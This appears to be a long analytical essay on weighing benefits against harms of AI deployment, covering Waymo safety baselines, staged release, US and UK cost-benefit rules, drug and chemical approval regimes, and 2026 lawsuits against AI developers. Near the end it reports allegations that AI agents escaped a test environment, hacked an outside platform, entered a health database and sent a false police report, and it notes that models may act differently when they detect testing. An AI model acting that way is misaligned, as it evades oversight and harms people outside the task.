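Crashes fall if each Waymo mile replaces more than 0.18 human-driven miles and rise if it replaces fewer, whatever happens to total traffic. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 percent before crashes rose. It probably replaces enough human driving to reduce crashes, but the benefit could be much smaller than the headline claim implies.

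Crash figures also leave out several other effects:

- **Congestion.** Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes a San Francisco report which blames ride-hailing for about half of the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016, and expects that robotaxis may add to it.
- **Jobs.** Drivers in Atlanta report lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The data are mixed. Quartz reports a 5.3 percent fall in trips per hour across five robotaxi areas, while Gridwise, the firm that supplied those data, found that San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. Some of any loss is a transfer to passengers or to Waymo.
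- **Faults that have not yet hurt anyone.** Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also looking into cars that passed stopped school buses.

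An analyst shouldn't count the recalls as a separate harm if the crash figures already include crashes caused by the same faults. The recalls matter mainly as evidence of future risk, especially on freeways, which the 82 percent figure doesn't cover.

### When the argument applies to frontier models

Waymo's case is strong because driving is a familiar job that already kills people, and because its cars' failures happen one at a time, so investigators can count them and the company can respond. Some uses of frontier models are similar. A hospital can compare how many cancers an AI system and radiologists miss on X-rays, and withdraw the system if it does worse. If the system does better, each month of delay in using it harms patients.

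The argument is much weaker when a developer defends a general release by pointing to cures that later models might find, since delaying today's chatbot may not delay those cures at all. It also fails where one accident could be catastrophic, because a developer can't wait to measure an accident rate and then correct the fault. In that case the time lost has to be weighed against the risk removed, as in the optimal timing models by Bostrom and by Acemoglu and Lensman.

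Even where delay does cost lives, the number depends on what other developers offer:

cost of delay = lives saved per year × years of delay × share that nobody else would save

Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year, but rivals' models would save 90 percent of the same people. Delaying its release by three months for extra testing would then lead to 25 more deaths, so the testing is worthwhile if it prevents more than 25 expected deaths. A developer therefore can't consistently claim both that rivals will release an equivalent system anyway and that its own delay would cause many deaths, because the rivals' systems would save nearly everyone its own would have saved.

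### "Do not deploy until proven safe"

People who demand proof of safety before release assume that tests can provide it and that waiting does no harm. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that waiting does do harm. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

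Regulators have an incentive to make this error. When they approve a drug that kills people, the victims' families know whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it could have saved them. But caution also saves lives. In the early 1960s, the regulator Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide in the United States, which spared many American children the severe birth defects it caused elsewhere.

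A fair account includes both the people a defective product would kill and the people who would die waiting for a safe one. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a further two-year trial would reveal whether it has a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people. If the chance of a defect is 10 percent, the trial prevents an expected 500 deaths from the defect (0.1 × 5,000), but the delay leads to an expected 1,800 (0.9 × 2,000). If the chance is 40 percent, the trial prevents 2,000 deaths and the delay leads to 1,200. The trial is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 29 percent. Counting only one of the two groups gives the same answer whatever the chance of a defect.

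Critics of AI make the same error when they treat a list of dangers as a complete case against release. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, concentrates on risks because that is its mandate. It doesn't claim to weigh all of AI's harms and benefits, so it isn't one-sided accounting. But a critic who cites it as evidence that AI does more harm than good leaves out the benefits, just as a developer who cites a survey of what users gain leaves out the harms.

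The other assumption, that tests can prove safety in advance, is often wrong too. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability, which would take test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo has only now approached that distance by carrying passengers.

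### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few people, watch what happens, and then expand, change or withdraw it. Waymo did this city by city. According to Teoh and colleagues, it drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and added San Francisco and Los Angeles over that period. Staged release is a third baseline, so a developer who defends full release has to show that it is better than both limited release and no release.

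Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of producing a net benefit of 100 a year and a 20 percent chance of producing a net harm of 500 a year. The first year of use reveals which is true, and the developer then withdraws the system if it is harmful.

| Choice | Expected result, year 1 | Expected result, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release at once | −20 | 80 | 60 |
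| Release to 5% of users, then expand if it does no harm | −1 | 80 | 79 |

Full release comes out 60 ahead of no release but 19 behind the staged release, which provides the same information at a twentieth of the risk. A developer might present the first comparison as proof that full release should go ahead.

Staged release isn't always best, because it makes most users wait a year for the benefit. If the possible harm were 100 instead of 500, full release would score 140 and staged release only 83.

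Staged release also depends on the small trial revealing the danger. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a system or when someone attacks it, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If the developer in the example learned nothing from the trial but took the absence of trouble as proof of safety, the expected total would be −21. The developer must also be able to stop the deployment. It can close an online service, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so it has to learn about the dangers before it publishes the files.

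## How regulators count costs and benefits

Early government cost-benefit analyses had many of the same faults as arguments for AI deployment. In the United States, the practice became law with Congress's *Flood Control Act* (1936), which allowed federal flood control projects if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. That phrase counted benefits to everyone who gained from a project, but the Act had no similar wording for costs.

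Some agencies soon claimed more than the direct benefits. The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation projects in the western states, also counted "secondary" benefits, such as the income that millers and bakers earned from wheat grown with a project's water. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), written by officials from several agencies, explains when this is legitimate. Without the project, the millers and bakers would usually have earned about as much by buying other wheat or putting their labour and machines to another use, so their income should not be counted as a benefit of the project. But if a miller pays $2 a bushel for the project's wheat, and extra wheat from elsewhere would have cost $2.10, the 10-cent difference is a real gain. So is the added income of a grain elevator that would otherwise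 have had unused space, though the officials expected such cases to be rare.

The Bureau disagreed and asked three economists to review its methods. Clark, Grant and Kelso (1952), in *Report of Panel of Consultants on Secondary or Indirect Benefits*, found that the agencies' documents contained most of the right concepts, but with "twists and one-sided applications". They wanted analysts to apply similar standards to the world with the project and the world without it. The money for a dam could have paid for something else with secondary benefits of its own, so an analyst who counts the dam's secondary benefits should also count those of the alternative.

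Because secondary benefits were so uncertain, Clark, Grant and Kelso also wanted agencies to report them separately. An agency would write the ratio for a project with $1.80 of benefits per dollar of cost as (1.15 + 0.65):1, where 0.65 is the secondary part. Readers could then see that the project's benefits would only just exceed its costs without the secondary part.

The panel stopped short of ruling out secondary benefits, so the dispute continued, according to Hufschmidt's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The president's budget office severely restricted the use of such benefits from the end of 1952, then withdrew its restrictions in 1962. In 1969 a federal task force proposed measuring a project's effect on regional income only inside the project's own region. That region would probably gain no matter how bad the project was for the country, according to Resources' *New Guidelines for Water*,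 and the analysis would miss losses elsewhere, such as those of southern farmers displaced by western irrigation. The Army Corps of Engineers now compares national benefits with national costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate*. Impact studies that credit a data centre with every local job it supports still make the Bureau's mistake.

### How US agencies analyse a rule

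Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, governs most federal rules. Agencies send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies must assess the costs and benefits of the available options, "including the alternative of not regulating", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*. OMB's instructions for doing this are in Circular A-4, which dates from 2003.

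Suppose an agency is considering a rule that would require filters on data centres' diesel generators. Its analysts first explain why the rule is needed, in this case because the owners don't pay for the harm their pollution does. They then set the baseline by forecasting emissions without the rule. If owners already plan to replace half the generators with batteries, the analysts can't credit the rule with the resulting drop in emissions. Next they compare several versions of the rule, here valuing each avoided death at $14.2 million, the Department of Transportation's figure.

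| Option | Yearly cost | Deaths avoided | Value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Basic filters | $10 million | 2 | $28.4 million | $18.4 million |
| Best filters | $40 million | 3 | $42.6 million | $2.6 million |

Basic filters are the better choice on these figures, because the best filters cost $30 million more and avoid one more death. An agency that compared the best filters only with having no rule would still approve them.

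The analysts then discount later effects. The 2003 circular uses a rate of 3 percent, based on how people trade present for future consumption, and a rate of 7 percent, based on the return on private capital. A benefit of $100 in thirty years counts as $41 at the first rate and $13 at the second. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs at one rate but not at the other, the agency should report both results.

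Some effects can't be priced. Under the circular, analysts should give physical quantities for these where they can, describe the rest, and calculate how large an unpriced effect would have to be to change the conclusion. That threshold is useful even when the effect's exact value is unknown. Suppose the best filters also keep soot off the homes of 100,000 neighbours. Their priced net benefit is $15.8 million a year lower than that of the basic filters, so they become the better choice if clean homes are worth more than $158 a year to each neighbour.

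Finally, the analysts describe who gains and who loses. Under the 2003 circular, this description is separate from the total, which counts every dollar equally. The main analysis covers US residents, and analysts report any effects abroad separately.

### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

OMB rewrote the circular in November 2023. It lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent, which makes the $100 benefit count as $55, and gave agencies more room to include effects abroad. It also let them weight gains and losses by income. With the exponent of 1.4 that OMB suggested, a dollar for someone on half the median income would count as about $2.64 (2^1.4).

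These changes had little time to affect policy. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, and OMB withdrew it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, told E&E News that revoking it was right (*Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, thought newer research justified a revision but had some reservations (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

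The 2003 circular is now back in force. President Donald Trump has also extended OIRA's review to regulators that were historically independent of the White House, as OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes. The requirement to analyse costs and benefits therefore covers more agencies.

Two specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from cost-benefit analysis, as reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026). Transfers cancel out in the total, so a net benefit figure helps little when the main question is who should pay whom.

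In Britain, the Treasury's Green Book gives officials similar instructions for public spending and policy. They should compare a range of options with a baseline and describe any effects they can't price. The standard discount rate has long been 3.5 percent, with lower rates for the distant future, and analysts may give extra weight to poorer households. The Green Book is mainly a guide to the government's own choices, so it doesn't require a private company to analyse a product launch.

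### What a tonne of carbon costs

The social cost of carbon is the best-known attempt to put one price on a harm to outsiders. Analysts begin with a forecast of emissions, population and income. They add a small amount of carbon dioxide in one year, use a climate model to see how much warmer each later year becomes, and estimate the effect on health, farming, property and so on. Then they discount the extra damage and divide by the number of tonnes added:

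social cost per tonne = Σₜ (damage with the added carbon − damage without it)ₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ tonnes added

Here t is the number of years after the emission and r is the discount rate. If we assume for simplicity that one tonne does $4 of damage worldwide every year forever, a tenth of it in the United States, the sum is the yearly damage divided by r.

| Discount rate | Everyone's damage | US damage only |
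|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $20 |
| 3% | $133 | $13 |
| 7% | $57 | $6 |

The climate science is the same in all six cells. Official US values have varied about as widely. Friedman reported in *The New York Times* that the figure was less than $5 a tonne under the first Trump administration and $190 under President Joe Biden. The lower figure included only damage within the United States and used the circular's higher discount rates. The higher figure included damage worldwide, used a rate of about 2 percent, and drew on newer research about damage, so standing and discounting don't explain the whole gap.

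One reason to give standing only to residents is that a national government answers to them and they pay for its rules. The case for including people abroad is that countries will otherwise emit too much. If ten countries each suffer a tenth of the damage and count only their own share, each will treat a $200 harm as a $20 one.

The federal government has largely stopped using any value for the social cost of carbon. According to OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Trump disbanded the group of agencies that produced the estimates, and federal policy no longer requires a uniform figure. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that agencies may price the damage from carbon emissions only where a statute "plainly" requires it. Argus Media reports that OMB expects such cases to be "few to none" and considers the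 uncertainties too great.

Estimates of the damage from carbon emissions are uncertain, but leaving the damage out of a total has the same effect as pricing it at zero, which is lower than either administration's figure. British analysts instead price carbon at the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets. They therefore don't need to estimate the damage, but their price is sensible only if the targets are.

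### Why AI has no equivalent of a tonne

Regulators can use one price for carbon because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a gas turbine in Memphis warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in Berlin, so they don't need to know who emitted it or why.

AI has no unit like that. Companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text, but a recipe and a working cyberattack can contain the same number of tokens. Model releases differ even more, because the harm from each depends on what the model can do, how good its safeguards are, who can use it and what rivals have already made available.

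The average external cost of a chatbot session would be a poor basis for a tax. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 sessions harm nobody, and the other helps a criminal do $10,000 of damage. The average external cost is then $10 a session. A $10 tax would deter a student who values a session at $5, but the criminal would still pay it. Better safeguards might prevent most of the damage without affecting the student.

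Narrower units are more promising. Analysts could estimate the cost of one kilowatt-hour of electricity at a particular place and hour, or of one false security report, and add up such costs for a particular product. Each false report took the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool, at least 90 minutes of combined work, which comes to at least $90 at $60 an hour.

Catastrophic risk would be much harder to include, because the analyst would need to know how much one more release changes the probability of a disaster. A figure for the "social cost of AI" could be far too low if it left this risk out, but if the analyst guessed at the change in probability, the figure would depend mostly on that guess.

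Even a good estimate of the social cost of AI would cover only harm. Analysts normally count the social cost of carbon alongside the value of the electricity or transport that produces the emissions, and they would need to count the social cost of AI alongside AI's benefits.

### Indirect benefits and indirect harms

Rules can have unintended effects. In 2002, Rascoff and Revesz observed in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that American judges and officials had become keen to find the new risks that safety rules create, but were paying little attention to the rules' side benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also significantly reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides.

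Rascoff and Revesz proposed a "mirror image principle", under which agencies treat indirect benefits and indirect harms alike. They accepted that some side benefits are too remote from a rule to count, as long as the same limit applied to harms. They compared the limit to a circle drawn around the rule's main effects. An agency may choose the circle's size, but it should use the same radius for benefits and harms.

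The principle is easy to apply to AI. A developer that credits a chatbot with medicines scientists might discover using it should also count weapons others might develop using it. A critic who blames the developer for encouraging its rivals to move faster should also credit it for any safety methods those rivals copy.

Leaving out all indirect effects can also produce the wrong verdict on a single technology, because those effects could be mostly good or mostly bad. Rascoff and Revesz argued that leaving them out makes an analysis poorer but doesn't systematically bias it, which may be true across many rules. They also recognised that a society may sometimes have reason to favour one side, as American courts do when they look especially closely at how a law might harm free speech.

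John Graham, a leading advocate of studying the side risks of rules, ran OIRA when it issued Circular A-4 a year later. Under the circular, analysts should look for both side benefits and side risks, and apply the same standards of evidence to both.

### When only the costs count

Arguments for deregulation can be one-sided in the opposite way from a product launch, counting what companies pay to comply with a rule but not what the rule does for other people. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also requires an estimate of the "total costs or savings" from each new or repealed rule.

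Suppose a rule costs companies $50 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm. Under a budget that counts only costs, repealing the rule counts as a $50 million saving, although society loses $250 million on balance. An agency could use that saving to make room for a new rule that does much less good.

Compliance costs don't appear in an agency's own budget, so officials may be tempted to ignore them. A limit on these costs gives officials a reason to remove old rules that no longer do much, but it can't show that repealing a particular rule is worthwhile. The same order (White House, 2025) reinstated the 2003 circular, under which agencies should still count the benefits lost through a repeal. Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, calls EPA's claims of huge savings from its repeals "a house of cards".

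In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA estimated the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year but stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios that not monetising an effect is different from not considering it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The agency promised to resume monetising these benefits once it had better models.

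Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes that EPA still reports the change in emissions. But few readers can compare tonnes of nitrogen oxides with millions of dollars. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) objects that putting a dollar value only on industry's costs will favour weaker rules.

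EPA could have avoided false precision by calculating a threshold, which is the circular's method for unpriced effects. At $14.2 million per death, the turbine rule would cover its cost by preventing about 1.6 deaths a year, even with no other benefits. Readers could then judge whether the evidence supports at least that many prevented deaths. Developers who think the harms of AI are too uncertain to price could publish the same kind of threshold.

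### Should anyone put a price on a life?

In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that human lives have no price, and that pricing them amounts to letting companies kill people for a fee. They also criticise the evidence behind the $6.1 million per life that EPA used at the time. That figure was based on studies in which workers received about $61 a year extra for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Workers may not know the risks, or may have no other jobs to choose from. Some studies found that unionised workers received more than twice as much as others for the same risk, and that white workers received far more than African American workers. Such figures may reflect bargaining power as well as how much people value safety.

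Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that discounting makes matters worse. At 7 percent a year, preventing 1,000 cancers twenty years from now counts the same as preventing about 260 today. They would rather have regulators act against serious threats before the science is settled, pay attention to the worst case, and ask who bears the harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *Your Money or Your Life*, published in The New Republic. He agreed that regulators should care about distribution, include benefits such as healthier ecosystems, and think harder about discounting lives. But he argued that they can't avoid pricing risk. If a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost $900 million a year and prevent five deaths, a regulator who adopts it is spending $180 million to prevent each death, and one who rejects it has decided that this is too much. Stating the price openly lets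 the public see the decision and compare it with others.

Sunstein also thought that precaution is no clear guide when every option carries risks, as when a drug company must prove a medicine is safe before selling it. Pricing costs and benefits can also support stricter regulation. For example, cost-benefit studies strengthened the case for removing lead from petrol.

Sunstein is persuasive about choices between levels of protection. Somebody has to decide how much to test a model, and refusing to estimate the deaths that testing might prevent would not make that decision more humane. His reply is weaker on rights. In a later exchange, he defended willingness to pay as evidence about people's welfare, which is what he thinks matters. Someone who never agreed to a risk may accept the price put on it as accurate and still deny that a company may impose it on her. Regulators can use prices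 to compare precautions and the law to decide which risks need consent.

### Cost-benefit analysis of AI itself

Governments have analysed the costs and benefits of AI rules more readily than those of deploying AI. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. It described the benefits, such as safer products and better protection of people's rights, mostly in words, so its figures mainly showed the costs.

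There is no well-known example of a government adding up all the costs and benefits of releasing a frontier model, including those to outsiders. The American procedure would not normally produce such an analysis, because Executive Order 12866 applies to agencies' decisions and a company needs no federal rule to launch a chatbot. If a government licensed these releases, its officials would have a decision to analyse.

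Governments study AI tools that their own staff use. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot separately and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. These studies can help an office decide whether to buy the software, but the office would still have to subtract the price of the licences and look for effects on people who don't work there.

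## Approval rules and legal tests that weigh benefit against harm

Some rules on radiation, medicines and hazardous chemicals require a company to show that a dangerous activity is worthwhile before starting it. British safety law instead requires an employer to justify any precautions it leaves out.

| Regime | Who makes the case | To whom | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses of radiation (UK) | Applicant | Ministers | The practice does more good than harm |
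| New drugs (US) | Drug company | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Trials show a benefit to patients that outweighs the risks |
| Very hazardous chemicals (EU) | Company seeking permission | European Commission | Benefits to society outweigh the risks and there is no suitable alternative |
| Risks from work (UK) | Employer | Courts | Further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth |

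### Radiation: is the practice worthwhile at all?

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations form the basis of most national rules, set out three principles in 2007. The first, justification, is that a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. The second is that operators should keep doses as low as is reasonable, and the third is that they must respect a limit for each person, normally 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. A small dose doesn't justify a practice that has no benefit, so international safety standards rule out frivolous uses of radioactive material in toys and jewellery.

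In October 2010 the UK's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that two new nuclear reactor designs were justified, following an application from the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body. He concluded that the benefits of secure, low-carbon electricity outweighed the harm radiation might do to people's health. He did not have to find that reactors were better than wind farms. The ICRP asks only for a positive net benefit, because it thinks finding the best alternative is beyond a radiation authority's job. A practice can therefore pass this test and still be worse than another option, as the full release was better than no release but worse than a staged one.

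The limit on individual doses protects people even when benefits to others outweigh the harm to them. Suppose a plant brings society a net benefit of $1 billion a year but would expose each member of one neighbouring family to 5 millisieverts. The plant passes the justification test, but its operator must still reduce the family's dose, however much everyone else gains.

### Drugs: benefit and risk to the same patient

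An American drug company has to give the FDA "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works. FDA staff then describe the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. They record the evidence and the remaining uncertainty under each heading before they reach a judgment, and they don't consider the drug's price.

The FDA approved natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. The makers suspended sales three months later because patients had developed a rare, often fatal brain infection. In the main trial, the drug had prevented about one relapse per patient every two years. Researchers put the risk of infection at roughly 1 in 1,000 over 18 months. Treating 1,000 patients for that long would prevent about 750 relapses and cause about one infection. Many patients wanted the drug back, and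 in June 2006 the FDA let sales resume under a programme that registered every patient and monitored them for symptoms of the infection.

The patients who risked infection from natalizumab were also the ones who would have fewer relapses, and each could refuse the drug. Approval is harder to justify when a medicine harms other people. In 2017, in response to the opioid epidemic, the National Academies advised the FDA to consider the effects of opioids on families and communities as well as on patients. In draft guidance in 2019, the FDA included risks to people other than the patient, such as a child who swallows a parent's pills. Decisions about deploying AI are more like the opioid case than the natalizumab one.

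### Chemicals: checking the applicant's own figures

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies need authorisation to keep using some of the most hazardous substances. A company that can't show adequate control of the risk must submit evidence that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The company usually writes the socio-economic analysis of those benefits and risks itself. One committee of the European Chemicals Agency checks the risks and another checks the economics, and then the European Commission decides.

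Anthropic also writes its own risk-benefit determination, but its executives make the final decision. A REACH applicant has to convince someone outside the company, who has good reason to be suspicious because the applicant gains from exaggerating the harm a refusal would cause.

Lost profit is the clearest example of this bias. If a company has to stop selling a product, competitors take over many of its sales, so part of its loss is a transfer to them. Applicants have nonetheless claimed lost profits for many years ahead. In 2021 the economics committee adopted a standard approach that normally counts only two to four years. Suppose an applicant earns €10 million a year from a chemical that would do €60 million of damage to health over a 12-year authorisation. If the applicant counts all 12 years of profit, its loss from a refusal is €120 million, which exceeds the damage and favours authorisation.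 If the committee counts four years, the loss is €40 million, which is less than the damage. The committee's correction shows the direction of the bias but not its size in a typical application.

Applicants also have a reason to understate the alternatives. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to sell two lead chromate pigments, which can cause cancer, for paints and road markings. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021. The General Court held that if doubt about the alternatives remains, the applicant has failed to prove its case. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to prove that its product had no suitable alternative.

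### UK safety law: justifying the missing precaution

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that supporting every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled for the miner's widow. It held that an employer must compare the risk with the cost of removing it, and may leave out a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown that this was true of the road that collapsed.

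The modern test can be written as a rule to take a precaution unless

cost > g × expected deaths avoided × value per death

where g is greater than 1. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, sets no fixed value for g, but its guidance refers to figures from about 2 to 10, with the higher ones for greater risks. Suppose a precaution costs £5 million and prevents one expected death, which officials value at £2 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. If g is 3, the employer has to pay for anything up to £6 million, so it must take the precaution.

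The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extends this protection to people who don't work for the employer. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, such as people who live beside a factory.

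This law contains little about benefits. A mine owner has to show that it has done enough to prevent accidents, but does not have to show that coal is worth digging.

### What would work for general-purpose models?

Developers know their models best, so it makes sense to give them the burden of proof and have someone else check their figures. Limits on individual risk could also apply directly to measurable harms, such as air pollution from a data centre's turbines.

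Drug trials are harder to copy for AI. Researchers could test natalizumab because it had one main purpose and they could count relapses, but a chatbot has thousands of uses and no single outcome to count. Even the FDA knows less about a drug's benefits and harms once it is on sale, since doctors may prescribe it for conditions that no trial covered.

The rules for medical radiation offer a better approach. The ICRP accepts the use of radiation in medicine in general, asks professional and health authorities to justify each type of procedure, and leaves the doctor to decide whether it is right for a particular patient. Regulators could similarly accept general-purpose models in principle but require evidence for each important type of use, such as reading X-rays or giving an agent control of a hospital's network.

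Some dangers don't depend on any approved use. A model could escape during testing, or thieves could steal it before release. The gross disproportion test suits these cases because it requires no list of uses. The developer would have to build a stronger test environment unless the cost was far greater than the risk it removed. For catastrophic risks, that comparison would still require a rough estimate of their probability.

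### The Federal Trade Commission's unfairness test

American law has no general approval system for AI models, but some laws require courts to weigh benefits against harms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice meets three conditions that Congress wrote into law in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC has to prove its case in court, so doubt favours the company, the reverse of the rule for drugs and lead pigments.

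Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so $2 losses to 40 million people could qualify. The victims don't have to be customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of strangers, who could not have avoided the harm by refusing to use the website.

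The unfairness test counts fewer effects than cost-benefit analysis does. In the example of the online service, users gain 60, the provider gains 15 and outsiders lose 70. The service passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the gains total 75. Under the unfairness test, the provider's profit is not in itself a benefit to consumers or competition, so the comparison is 60 to 70 and the service could fail. But if the 70 were lost wages, it might not count as an injury to consumers.

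In 2026 the FTC began investigating leading AI companies. It confirmed to CBS News that it has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October.

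The FTC may never weigh benefits in the investigation, because it can also act against deceptive practices. A company that misleads customers about its safeguards can't defend itself by showing that its product is useful.

### California's law and the suits of November 2026

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In many consumer cases, courts decide what is unfair by weighing the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm. Other courts use the FTC's test or ask whether the conduct violates an established legal policy.

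On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) opens by describing attacks that AI agents allegedly carried out without human control. In July, hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked an outside platform. Others allegedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police.

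The nonprofits then argue in the complaint that AI could cause a catastrophe, mostly using the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. They also argue that no reliable method exists to control these systems.

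In their complaint, the nonprofits object to five practices, including building superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. California courts decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable largely by comparing the harm with the social usefulness of the conduct, so benefits could matter under that claim too.

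Executives' warnings are useful evidence because their companies can hardly dismiss them as hostile. But the same executives predict enormous benefits. A judge who accepted Amodei's 25 percent figure as evidence of harm but rejected his forecasts of medical progress as marketing would be applying two standards of proof. Both are predictions rather than measurements, and both come from someone with a financial interest in AI.

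The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit, and to stop AI from directing research into stronger AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). Existing products could stay on sale, so the benefit lost would be whatever better models would have added to the $172 billion a year that American users are estimated to gain from AI already. The harm avoided must likewise be limited to the dangers that better models would have added, because the order would not remove the dangers of systems already in use. Covering five developers would weaken the argument that others will deploy anyway, but developers outside the suit could continue.

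A freeze also has to be compared with narrower orders. Suppose future models would bring 100 units of benefit and 130 units of harm, with 90 of those 130 coming from agents escaping their developers' control.

| Order | Benefits | Harm | Cost of containment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | 0 | −30 |
| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective containment | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The nonprofits' case for a freeze is strongest if they are right that effective containment is impossible. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive, but thinks they wrongly assume that a system can't be controlled unless it is fully understood. People manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them fully. He expects winning the injunction to be much harder than winning the argument that AI is risky.

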